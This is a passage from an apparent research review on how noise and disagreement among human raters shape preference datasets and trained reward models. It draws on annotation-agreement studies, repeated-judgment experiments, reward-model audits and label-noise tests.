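Doubling both b for poems and every gap between poems leaves all the log odds unchanged. So the data can't determine the ratio between the values of b for poems and code, though they can determine the ratios between the raters' values of a.

Expert raters can provide part of the answer. If an experienced editor has log odds of 2 on pairs of poems where the average rater has 1, and both apply the same standard, the average rater is twice as noisy, and their choices understate the gaps between poems relative to the editor's. But comparisons within each domain cannot show whether the editor is noisier on poems than programmers are on code.

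### Assumptions and data that break the tie

One solution is to assume that some feature matters equally in both domains, much as Allison assumed that some factors had equal effects for men and women. Suppose a reward model learns weights of 1 for both grammar and originality in advertising copy, but 0.5 for grammar and 0.75 for originality in stories. Suppose also that each domain has one noise scale for both features. The table gives the true weights in stories under three assumptions, in units where the weights in copy are 1.

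| Assumption | Noise in stories relative to copy | Grammar in stories | Originality in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is equal in both domains | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Grammar matters equally | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Originality matters equally | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

All three fit the choices equally well, but they lead to different conclusions about whether originality matters less, more or the same in stories. This is why Kuha and Mills object that such constraints only move the assumptions from one part of the model to another. With several features, a developer can test whether the features' weights all shrink by the same factor, but the test can't distinguish greater noise from a uniformly weaker preference.

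The developer could control this comparison better by planting the same fault in both domains, such as a fixed number of spelling mistakes, but would still have to assume that the fault makes a story worse by as much as it does an advertisement. A reward model that shares weights between domains already relies on implicit assumptions of this kind, so the gaps it learns for poems depend partly on how the network generalises from other text.

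Comparisons between domains let a developer measure the reward gap in one domain against the gap in another. Suppose a good program has a reward of 2 and a bad one has a reward of 0, and raters judge whether a poem or a program better answers its prompt. If the bad poem ties with the bad program and the good poem ties with the good program, the gap between the poems must also be 2. If the bad ones tie but the good program usually beats the good poem, the gap between the poems is smaller. The developer doesn't need to know how noisy these comparisons are, because equal rewards produce a tie at any noise scale.

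If raters favour programs in general by a constant amount, both results shift equally, so the developer can check whether the log odds are the same for the good pair and the bad pair instead of looking for ties. This check fails if that bias or the noise differs between the two comparisons. Raters may also have no clear standard for deciding whether a sonnet answers its prompt better than a sorting algorithm does.

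Absolute judgments can help too, but a single pass mark isn't enough. Programs that average 2 above the mark pass 88% of the time if the raters' noise scale is 1. Poems that average 3 above it pass only 82% of the time if the noise scale is 2, although they are better. Kuha and Mills derive the same kind of reversal for a treatment that increases both the average outcome and its variability. Two different marks, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", are enough to recover both the reward and the noise scale of each response, as Fang and colleagues prove for the Gaussian model. The distance between the marks serves as the unit of reward, so it has to represent the same difference in reward in both domains.

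Kuha and Mills recommend measuring the unobserved quality in several ways. In their setting, three or more separate indicators are enough if at least two of them work the same way in both groups. For poems and programs, that condition may be the hardest to meet.

Response times carry more information than choices about the size of the gap between two options. Xing analysed the experiment with rotated bars, where the experimenters had set the angles. The true gaps were therefore known, and differences in sensitivity between participants could not come from different tastes. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, against 0.0001 bits for one choice. That is still very little, so a developer would need many response times. Xing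 also cautions that difficulty itself affects how long people take, so a large but hidden difference may take as long to judge as a small and obvious one.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use response times to train reward models. Because some annotators are faster than others and some tasks take longer, the method compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator. Within each group, it trains the model to give faster comparisons larger reward differences. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of the data.

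This could help a developer learn which gaps between poems are larger than others. But people may read poems and code at different speeds for reasons unrelated to quality, so the method would have to treat the two domains as separate groups and would not put them on a common scale. Kaufmann and colleagues also use agreement between annotators as a sign of strong preference. But when annotators share the same tastes, their agreement depends on g/s, just as their choices do, so low agreement about poems could again mean either small gaps or noisy annotators.

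## Annotation studies: how far rater noise differs by domain, topic and group

Annotators disagree far more about some material than about other material. They may also make more random errors on that material, but this is less certain because most datasets contain only one judgment of each item from each rater. The few studies that repeat judgments find a good deal of random error, but they don't compare the same raters across domains such as poetry and code.

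### Agreement in preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counts a pair of responses as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
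| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Rater's task | Pick the better response or declare a tie | Score each response on a five-point scale |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Both values are low, but the gap between them doesn't show that MultiPref's raters were noisier, because they did a different task on different prompts.

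*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, seems to offer a direct comparison of domains. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English. These figures suggest that raters rarely disagree, and that they agree about as well on general prompts as on code.

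However, the team calculated these agreement figures after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, and the team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, as it had for HelpSteer2. This kind of filter can produce agreement even when judgments are random. If five raters choose between two responses at random, at least three always match, so the three most similar judgments agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but the filter still raises agreement. HelpSteer2's filtered preference judgments have a kappa of 0.878, against 0.389 for the unfiltered scores.

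Even the lower kappa for other languages may reflect less varied preferences rather than more noise. Weighted kappa is roughly a reliability ratio, so it falls when true preferences vary less, even if the error stays the same. Preferences had a standard deviation of 1.70 in the multilingual subset and 2.04 for general prompts. Combined with the kappas, these figures imply that the variance of the remaining disagreement is about 0.46 for the multilingual subset and 0.47 for general prompts. The multilingual raters also worked for a different vendor, which may have trained them to give milder judgments.

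A smaller study avoids the filtering problem. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had about nine people rate each response to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Differences between the responses accounted for only 24% of the variance in one person's text ratings, and averaging nine raters raised this share to 74%. The remaining variance combines random error with differences of taste. Broukhim and colleagues also collect agreement rates from earlier work, which range from 73–77% for summaries to 60% for music, with helpful and harmless chat responses at 63%. They warn that such percentages are not directly comparable across studies.

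### Differences between topics

Comparing topics within one study avoids some of these problems because the raters and instructions stay the same. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked six crowdworkers whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of raters agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics such as violent crime, border control and Islam, but 91% to 95% of the time on comments that rejected or cheered for a party. Each contested topic had only 10 to 20 comments, so a few unusual ones could change its figure considerably.

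Part of the difference also comes from how often each label applies. The raters marked only 2% to 8% of the comments cheering for the far-right party AfD as hostile to immigrants. Two people who marked 5% of comments at random would agree 90.5% of the time, because both would usually say no. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.50 for these comments and 0.51 for comments on migration policy, although raw agreement was 95% for the first and 73% for the second.

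Correcting for chance has drawbacks when one label is rare. In an example from *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), one annotator finds a single hateful post among 100 and another finds none, so they agree on 99% of the posts but their kappa is 0. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, also cautions that label imbalance and missing data affect reliability estimates. Still, agreement in Hakimi and colleagues' data seems to differ by topic even after the correction. Alpha was 0.29 for 41 comments about Ukraine and 0.73 for 22 about Afghanistan, Syria and Turkey.

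Some of the disagreement was systematic. One rater marked 65% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the other five marked between 18% and 33%. On the comments cheering for the AfD, the same rater was no stricter than the others. Random mistakes would not produce such a large difference on one topic and none on another, so this rater probably applied a consistent, stricter standard to economic complaints.

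The way a question is asked can also create disagreement. In an earlier pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten raters a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. They then split the task into two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. The new raters reached an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49, but two people had also been screened out, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

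### Taste, unclear prompts and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. They developed a list of ten causes, and three of them then applied it to 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
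| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Another user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky", and raters disagreed about which version they liked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from annotators' mistakes. Reward models often still strongly favour one response on pairs where raters disagree.

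This is plausible, but the method can't establish it. The researchers identified what raters could reasonably have disagreed about without asking them or having them judge the pairs again. A rater with no settled view on length might prefer the long answer today and the short one next week, and the researchers would still list length as the cause. They also didn't always agree with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Each dataset had 50 examples, so the 14% for errors in MultiPref is only seven pairs.

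It is also unclear from the pattern of the ratings whether raters disagree because of taste or error. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness, and that raters took opposite sides on 46% of MultiPref pairs. They interpret these splits as evidence of structured disagreement, but four raters with identical tastes who each pick the better response 80% of the time would still take opposite sides on 59% of pairs. HelpSteer2's ratings for correctness were polarised just as often as those for helpfulness, which would be surprising if taste were the main cause. Raters agreed completely on harmlessness in 87% of MultiPref examples, but this may be because most responses contained nothing harmful.

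### What a second round of ratings would show

Suppose a developer collects comparisons of poems and comparisons of recipes, and in both domains 80% of raters choose response A. The poem raters all have the same taste, but each has an 80% chance of picking A on any given day. The recipe raters make no random errors, and 80% of them always prefer A while 20% always prefer B. Later, the same people judge the same pairs again without remembering their first choices.

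| | Poems | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing A in the first round | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that two raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| Raters who repeat their own choice | 68% | 100% |
| Those who first chose B and now choose A | 80% | 0% |

In the first round, raters split 80–20 in favor of A in both domains, so the reward model learns the same gap of 1.39 for each. The second round shows that the poem raters who chose B were making mistakes, while the recipe raters who chose B preferred it. If the developer asked each poem rater many times and kept that rater's most common choice, nearly everyone would choose A. Doing the same for recipes would leave the split at 80–20.

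Most real domains fall between these extremes. If p is a rater's own probability of choosing A, then

repeat consistency − agreement between raters = 2 × variance of p across raters.

The difference is zero for poems because every rater has the same p. For recipes it is 32 percentage points, because p is 1 for four-fifths of the raters and 0 for the rest. Comparing these two rates on the same pairs therefore lets a developer measure how much raters' stable preferences differ.

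Repeated choices can't distinguish noise from weak preference, so repeated numerical scores are more useful. If a rater scores the same items twice and the errors are independent, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the error variance. A developer can compare that variance between domains if raters use the scale the same way in both, but raters who hedge by scoring near the middle would make noisy impressions look more consistent than they are.

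### Studies that repeat the judgments

Few studies have raters label the same item twice, partly because doing so doubles the cost of each item. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that the extra work can make raters careless or tired, which would lower their consistency. Raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would raise their consistency.

The results so far vary widely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed little with one another on overall similarity (alpha of 0.37) or similarity of meaning (0.33). But when annotators saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from consistent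 differences between annotators than from random error, although one point on this scale can still be a large error.

Other raters were less consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label sentences from research papers, including whether each sentence was annoying, with 80 hidden repeats per annotator. On the repeats, the first annotator gave the same "annoying" label 61 times and the second 67 times, a difference small enough to be chance. The ten ChatGPT users who compared pairs of answers twice, three days apart, made the same choice 68% of the time. These three studies used different tasks, scales and delays, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of material produces more noise.

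In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation was between people who each gave a clear answer. But this method can miss inconsistency within a person, who may be confident of one answer today and equally confident of a different one next month.

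The largest test on preference data uses similar items instead of exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses in their own conversations, and PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. They looked for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

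| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference between the two ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If only 20% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall average to be 23.7. The median rater's rate of 56% would fit that average more easily. PRISM's true rate of inconsistency is therefore uncertain. Comparing it with the PluriHarms rate would be unreliable anyway, because the researchers accepted less similar pairs in PluriHarms.

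One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined this and 43 other cases in which a person gave different ratings to exactly the same prompt and response. They judged that 25 of the 44 involved content on which nobody would have a real preference, and that in another 14 the rater had probably formed an opinion on the spot. Because they selected only cases in which the ratings differed, the sample doesn't show how common such inconsistency is.

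PluriHarms gives a better idea of how much a rater's judgments usually vary. It includes three pairs of prompts that word the same request differently. In 281 judgments of these pairs, a rater's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Some of this variation may be a stable response to the wording rather than noise, and would recur if the rater saw the same two prompts again.

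Raters in the less consistent half also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is directionally biased. The limits of the scale could also explain this pattern, since someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency would then favour strict raters over lenient ones, even if the strict raters were no more reliable.

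### Separating items, annotators and situations

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use a single statistical model to divide disagreement into item difficulty, annotators' stable tendencies and situational error, such as a lapse caused by tiredness. They apply the model to 500 items on which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation was valid, without knowing whose it was.

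In the first analysis, a label counts as an error if it differs from the consensus. The variance in the log-odds of an error was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds of labelling. Item difficulty accounts for 80% of the combined variance from these three sources.

However, these figures leave out most of the rater noise. The model is logistic, so it includes a random term with a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. When an annotator changes a label for no reason, that change falls mainly under this term. The estimate of 0.05 measures only how much error rates shifted between rounds. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the other variances are relative to this fixed noise.

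A second analysis comes closer to measuring noise, because it counts a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. The variance between items fell to almost zero, while the variance between annotators rose to 1.41. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation above this would reject about 21%, and an annotator one standard deviation below would reject about 2%.

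This could mean that some annotators are much noisier than others, or that some judge more strictly. A third analysis supports the second explanation. When annotators judged everyone's labels, they differed greatly in how often they accepted a label (a standard deviation of 1.08 in log odds) but hardly at all in how often others accepted theirs (0.13). With only four annotators, all of these estimates are weak evidence about raters in general.

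The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones, though this is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. But the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items. In this task, a developer who used disagreement between annotators to find the labels they would later reject would have picked out the wrong items.

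### Groups, languages and expertise

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from several English-speaking countries with labels from randomly formed groups of annotators. Agreement between countries was 2.6 standard deviations below the average for the random groups, so nationality affects what people consider hateful. The result doesn't show that raters in any one country are noisier than those in another.

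Very little data can show whether some groups of raters are noisier than others, because that requires repeat judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. In their analysis of PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were. That is some evidence against large differences in noise between groups, but it comes from 100 people rating one kind of content, and it can't rule out small differences.

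The language of a task might affect how consistently people label hate speech, because people tend to react less strongly to offensive phrases in their second language. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran give this as a reason for testing the effect in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. A weaker reaction could also change the average label without making the labels less consistent.

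Evidence about expertise is mostly indirect. HelpSteer3 used software engineers for code and people with relevant degrees for science, so its subsets differ in both domain and raters. In the study of TikTok comments, an expert relabelled 120 items. The expert's kappa with individual crowdworkers averaged 0.65, while the crowdworkers' kappa with one another averaged 0.47. This would happen if the expert made fewer random errors. For example, if crowdworkers were right 80% of the time, they would agree with each other on 68% of items and with a perfect expert on 80%. But it would also happen if the expert's standards lay in the middle of the group's.

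### Fatigue and exposure

Tiredness can add random error, but it can also push many raters in the same direction. In short sessions, the effect on average ratings seems small. In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants worked faster over the course of 20 comparisons, but their ratings did not drift. However, the researchers had removed distressing material, and professional annotators work for much longer.

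Changes between days may matter more. In the study of research papers, one annotator found 5.6% of recent sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined tweets that several people had labelled. Kappa was 0.98 when they all labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Tweet length made almost no difference. Fatigue and drift could explain the drop in agreement over time, but annotators who worked at the same moment may also have discussed their answers or shared the same passing influences, so their near-perfect agreement does not prove that their labels were better.

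*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how conditions that raters share could affect a reward model. Suppose raters are under strain when they make 20% of the judgments, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting response. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53% to 47%, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12 in favour of the comforting response. A second round of ratings would reveal the error only if the raters were no longer under strain.

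The paper predicts that the shift would be largest on prompts about distress or loneliness and smallest on neutral questions. If so, a reward model would over-reward comforting responses on some topics even if rater noise were the same everywhere. The paper proposes an audit and a pilot study but reports no results from either. Its figures for the size of the shift are illustrative, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. Testing whether raters' preferences change as they see more disturbing material would require records that only AI developers and their contractors hold.

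## Tests on trained reward models: do they under-reward or over-reward?

Theory predicts that a reward model trained on comparisons will learn smaller gaps where raters are noisier. Reward models trained on real labels show little sign of this on pairs that raters dispute, and those trained on majority labels tend to learn gaps that are too large overall. But raters also disagree because of taste and the responses themselves, so these results can't isolate the effect of noise. Experiments that add noise isolate it better, although some add it evenly across the data.

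### Reward gaps on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained each kind of model twice, once on the majority's choice for each pair and once on every rater's label. They compared the reward gaps on held-out pairs with different levels of agreement. Agreed pairs were those where no rater rejected the majority's choice. Agreed ties were those where most raters called the responses equal. Strongly diverging pairs were those where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it.

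For the Bradley-Terry models, the table gives the average predicted chance that a rater prefers the response the model scores higher. The lowest possible value is 50%.

| Type of pair | MultiPref: pairs | Majority labels | All labels | HelpSteer2: pairs | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% | 298 | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed ties | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% | 117 | 67.3% | 63.1% |
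| Diverging | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% | 147 | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly diverging | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% | 69 | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 500 | 76.2% | 64.7% | 576 | 72.5% | 68.8% |

If diverging pairs had the same true gaps as agreed pairs but twice the noise scale, the 78.6% figure would fall to about 66% on diverging pairs. On MultiPref, the figure rises slightly instead. Training on all labels lowers every figure, but those for agreed and diverging pairs stay within a point of each other. On HelpSteer2, the prediction is 3 to 4 points less decisive on diverging pairs. With so few pairs of each type, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

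HelpSteer2 also has ratings, so Zhang and colleagues could train regression models on them. These are the average differences between the two predicted scores:

| Type of pair | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed ties | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Diverging | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All pairs | 0.683 | 0.565 |

Both tables follow an early version of the paper. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML differs only in the regression results for majority labels, where the gap is 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones. With majority labels, the gap is therefore 22% smaller on diverging pairs than on agreed pairs in the published version, and 13% smaller in the early one. With training on all labels, it is 15% smaller on diverging pairs.

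Measured against individual raters, training on majority labels gives the winning response too large a lead overall, as expected from the algebra of majority voting. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels predicted that raters would agree with its rankings 76.2% of the time on average, but individual raters agreed only 66.3% of the time. For the model trained on all labels, the predicted and actual rates were 64.7% and 64.8%. The pattern was similar but smaller on HelpSteer2, where the predicted and actual rates were 72.5% and 68.3% for majority labels, and 68.8% and 67.8% for all labels.

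### Why disputed pairs keep their gaps

Majority voting explains part of the result, because it gives a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote the same label. Huang, Zong and colleagues make the same criticism of direct preference optimization in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. But voting can't explain the whole result, because the gaps on diverging pairs remain large when the model trains on all labels.

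A second cause is that the network learns from features that agreed and disputed pairs share. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time overall, almost unanimously for some prompts and by a narrow margin for others. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85 for both. The network can shrink the gap on disputed pairs only as far as it can predict which pairs people will dispute, and that seems to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues trained models specifically to capture disagreement, and these ranked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than another pair 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary reward models, judged by how small their gaps were, did so 44% to 49% of the time.

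Sorting pairs by a handful of votes also makes differences in noise look smaller than they are. Suppose raters pick the better response 90% of the time on half the pairs and 70% of the time on the other half, so the true reward gaps are 2.20 and 0.85. If four raters judge each pair, they will agree by chance on some of the harder pairs and split on some of the easier ones. A reward model that had learned every gap correctly would then show an average gap of 1.83 on the unanimous pairs and 1.27 on the split ones. The average gap on split pairs would be 70% of that on unanimous pairs, even though the true gap on the harder pairs is only 39% of that on the easier ones.

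Finally, the true gaps are probably not equal. Zhang and colleagues leave pairs with only slight rater preferences out of the diverging group, which favours pairs with very different responses. A long answer and a very short one differ in many features, and a network that adds up weighted features will usually give such a pair a large gap in one direction or the other. Agreed ties, whose responses may be more alike, have much smaller gaps. The tables also record the size of the gap but not its direction, so errors in both directions count as decisiveness instead of cancelling out.

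Results from an AI judge support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues prompted a language model to choose between the same responses or declare a tie. On MultiPref, it chose a winner for 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of diverging pairs and 42.6% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%. Noise in the raters' labels can't have caused this pattern, because the judge wasn't trained on them, but large differences between the responses could have.

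The experiment doesn't show whether reward models compress gaps where raters make more random errors, because most of the disputes may come from taste.

### Audits of disciplines, groups and dialects

Audits of reward models find large differences between groups, but they rarely measure the noise in anyone's judgments. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested eight reward models on 2,000 abstracts from each of eight academic disciplines. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the real abstract. Since experts had written all the abstracts, Song and colleagues assumed that the disciplines deserved equal average scores.

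For every reward model, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of disciplines had significantly different average scores. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are significant, but some of these were not small. The reported test statistics imply that discipline accounted for between 3% and 18% of the variance in a model's scores. The models also tended to favour the same disciplines. The average scores by discipline from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B had a correlation above 0.8 with those from five of the other seven models.

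These differences are in the level of the scores, which comparisons within a prompt don't determine. Unequal noise among raters might explain the differences, but so might length, technical vocabulary or the network's starting weights. The assumption of equal quality is also doubtful, since equally expert papers can have abstracts that differ in clarity.

Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two that ranked highest on a standard benchmark had the smallest differences relative to their average score, at 9.8% and 12.5%, compared with as much as 263% for the others. But this measure depends on an arbitrary zero point. If two disciplines score 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the average, and adding 10 to both scores reduces it to 9%. The share of variance doesn't depend on the zero point, and by that measure Nemotron was the second most unequal of the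 eight models, at 16%.

Other audits compare reward models with the people they are supposed to represent. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, examined nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They measured how well reward models agree with each group's judgments and how the models score responses associated with each group, and found significant discrepancies. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions that reward models favour with those of social groups. Models differ in how closely they match a given group, but they consistently match the same groups better than others.

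A reward model can show low agreement with a group because that group's test judgments are noisy. Suppose a model has learned everyone's preferences perfectly, and the true reward gap between the two responses in every pair is 1. It will agree with 73% of judgments from raters with a noise scale of 1, but only 62% from raters with a noise scale of 2. An auditor could report that the model serves the second group badly, even though its rewards are right for both.

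Uneven sampling is another explanation. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) attributes unfair reward models to demographic skews in preference data, and Li and colleagues also point to uneven rater populations. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by a gap of 1, 40% prefer B by the same gap, and everyone has a noise scale of 1. The pooled labels favour A by 54.6% to 45.4%, so the reward model scores A 0.19 higher. Two equal-sized groups would produce the same split if the group that prefers B had a noise scale of about 1.75. The audits can't tell these cases apart, but repeated judgments from the same raters could help.

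Audits can rule out differences in content more easily. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, tests for bias against African American Language by comparing how reward models treat texts in that dialect and paired texts in White Mainstream English. Pairing keeps the meaning roughly constant, so a lower score for one version is better evidence of bias than a lower average for economics abstracts. But the lower score doesn't identify the cause. Raters might have disliked the dialect, rarely seen it in the responses they judged, or judged it less consistently.

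### Noise spread evenly over the data

Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by deliberately corrupting the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 labels with seven levels, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their reward model uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. In one test, they replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random levels, then measured how often the reward model ranked the better response first on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers.

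| Labels replaced | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

The average falls slowly at first, which fits the theory. Random replacement leaves some of the replaced labels correct by chance. If all the original labels state a preference and are correct, replacing 75% of them leaves 57% correct and 32% reversed. With enough data, a reward model can still recover the order of the responses from these labels. But the gaps between the responses' rewards should shrink considerably, and accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order.

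Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal, because safety scores held up better than those for reasoning or harder chat. The reasoning results make such comparisons risky. Reasoning accuracy falls to 61.9% when half the labels are random, rises to 72.4% when three-quarters are random, and is still 66.8% when all of them are. Differences between training runs, or a feature of the test that a model can exploit without useful labels, could produce swings this large.

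On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, making all the labels random cut accuracy from 87.3% to 39.8% on safety but only from 51.5% to 49.8% on code. The model was close to guessing on code even with the original labels, perhaps because HelpSteer2 excludes prompts containing code, so the small drop doesn't show that rewards for code resist noise.

In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label. However, this kind of error never reverses a preference, since a response rated slightly better can only become equal or clearly better.

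Both tests corrupt labels at the same rate regardless of topic. Splitting the results by category shows which test questions uniform noise harms most, but not what happens when raters are noisier in one category than in another.

### Noise tied to content

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the chance of a wrong label depend on what the teacher was judging, using simulated robots rather than language models. The teacher was a program that compared pairs of short movements using the true reward. They flipped some of its labels, trained a reward model on the resulting data, and used that model to train the robot. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how well the robot actually performed.

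The experiment compared uniform label flips with flips concentrated on particular pairs, with the same share of wrong labels in both cases. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training when 30% of labels were wrong.

| Which labels were flipped | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that differ in the force applied at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
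| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Both similar and almost equally scored | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage depending on where they fall. For the half-cheetah and the quadruped, all four kinds of concentrated noise were worse than uniform noise, while for the walker none was. The results are averages of five runs, with standard deviations between 70 and 230, so many individual differences are uncertain. The results were more consistent at a noise rate of 10%. Across all eight kinds of concentrated noise tested, the robots ended with a lower reward than under uniform noise in 83% of comparisons. The kinds that combined the reward model's uncertainty with similarity or joint forces were worse than uniform noise in every comparison.

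The use of RIME complicates the comparison, because this learning algorithm tries to detect and correct wrong labels and was designed with uniform noise in mind. Part of the damage may come from errors that RIME missed or from correct labels that it changed. When Li and colleagues tried three algorithms without such a filter, at least one of them often did better than RIME.

The errors in this experiment also differ from rater noise. The researchers flipped the label of every pair whose reward model scores differed by less than a cut-off. These errors are systematic because a teacher who judged such a pair again would make the same mistake, so collecting more labels of the same pair would only reinforce them. Random errors leave a majority of correct labels if they affect fewer than half of the judgments. The experiment may therefore overstate the harm that unequal random noise would cause.

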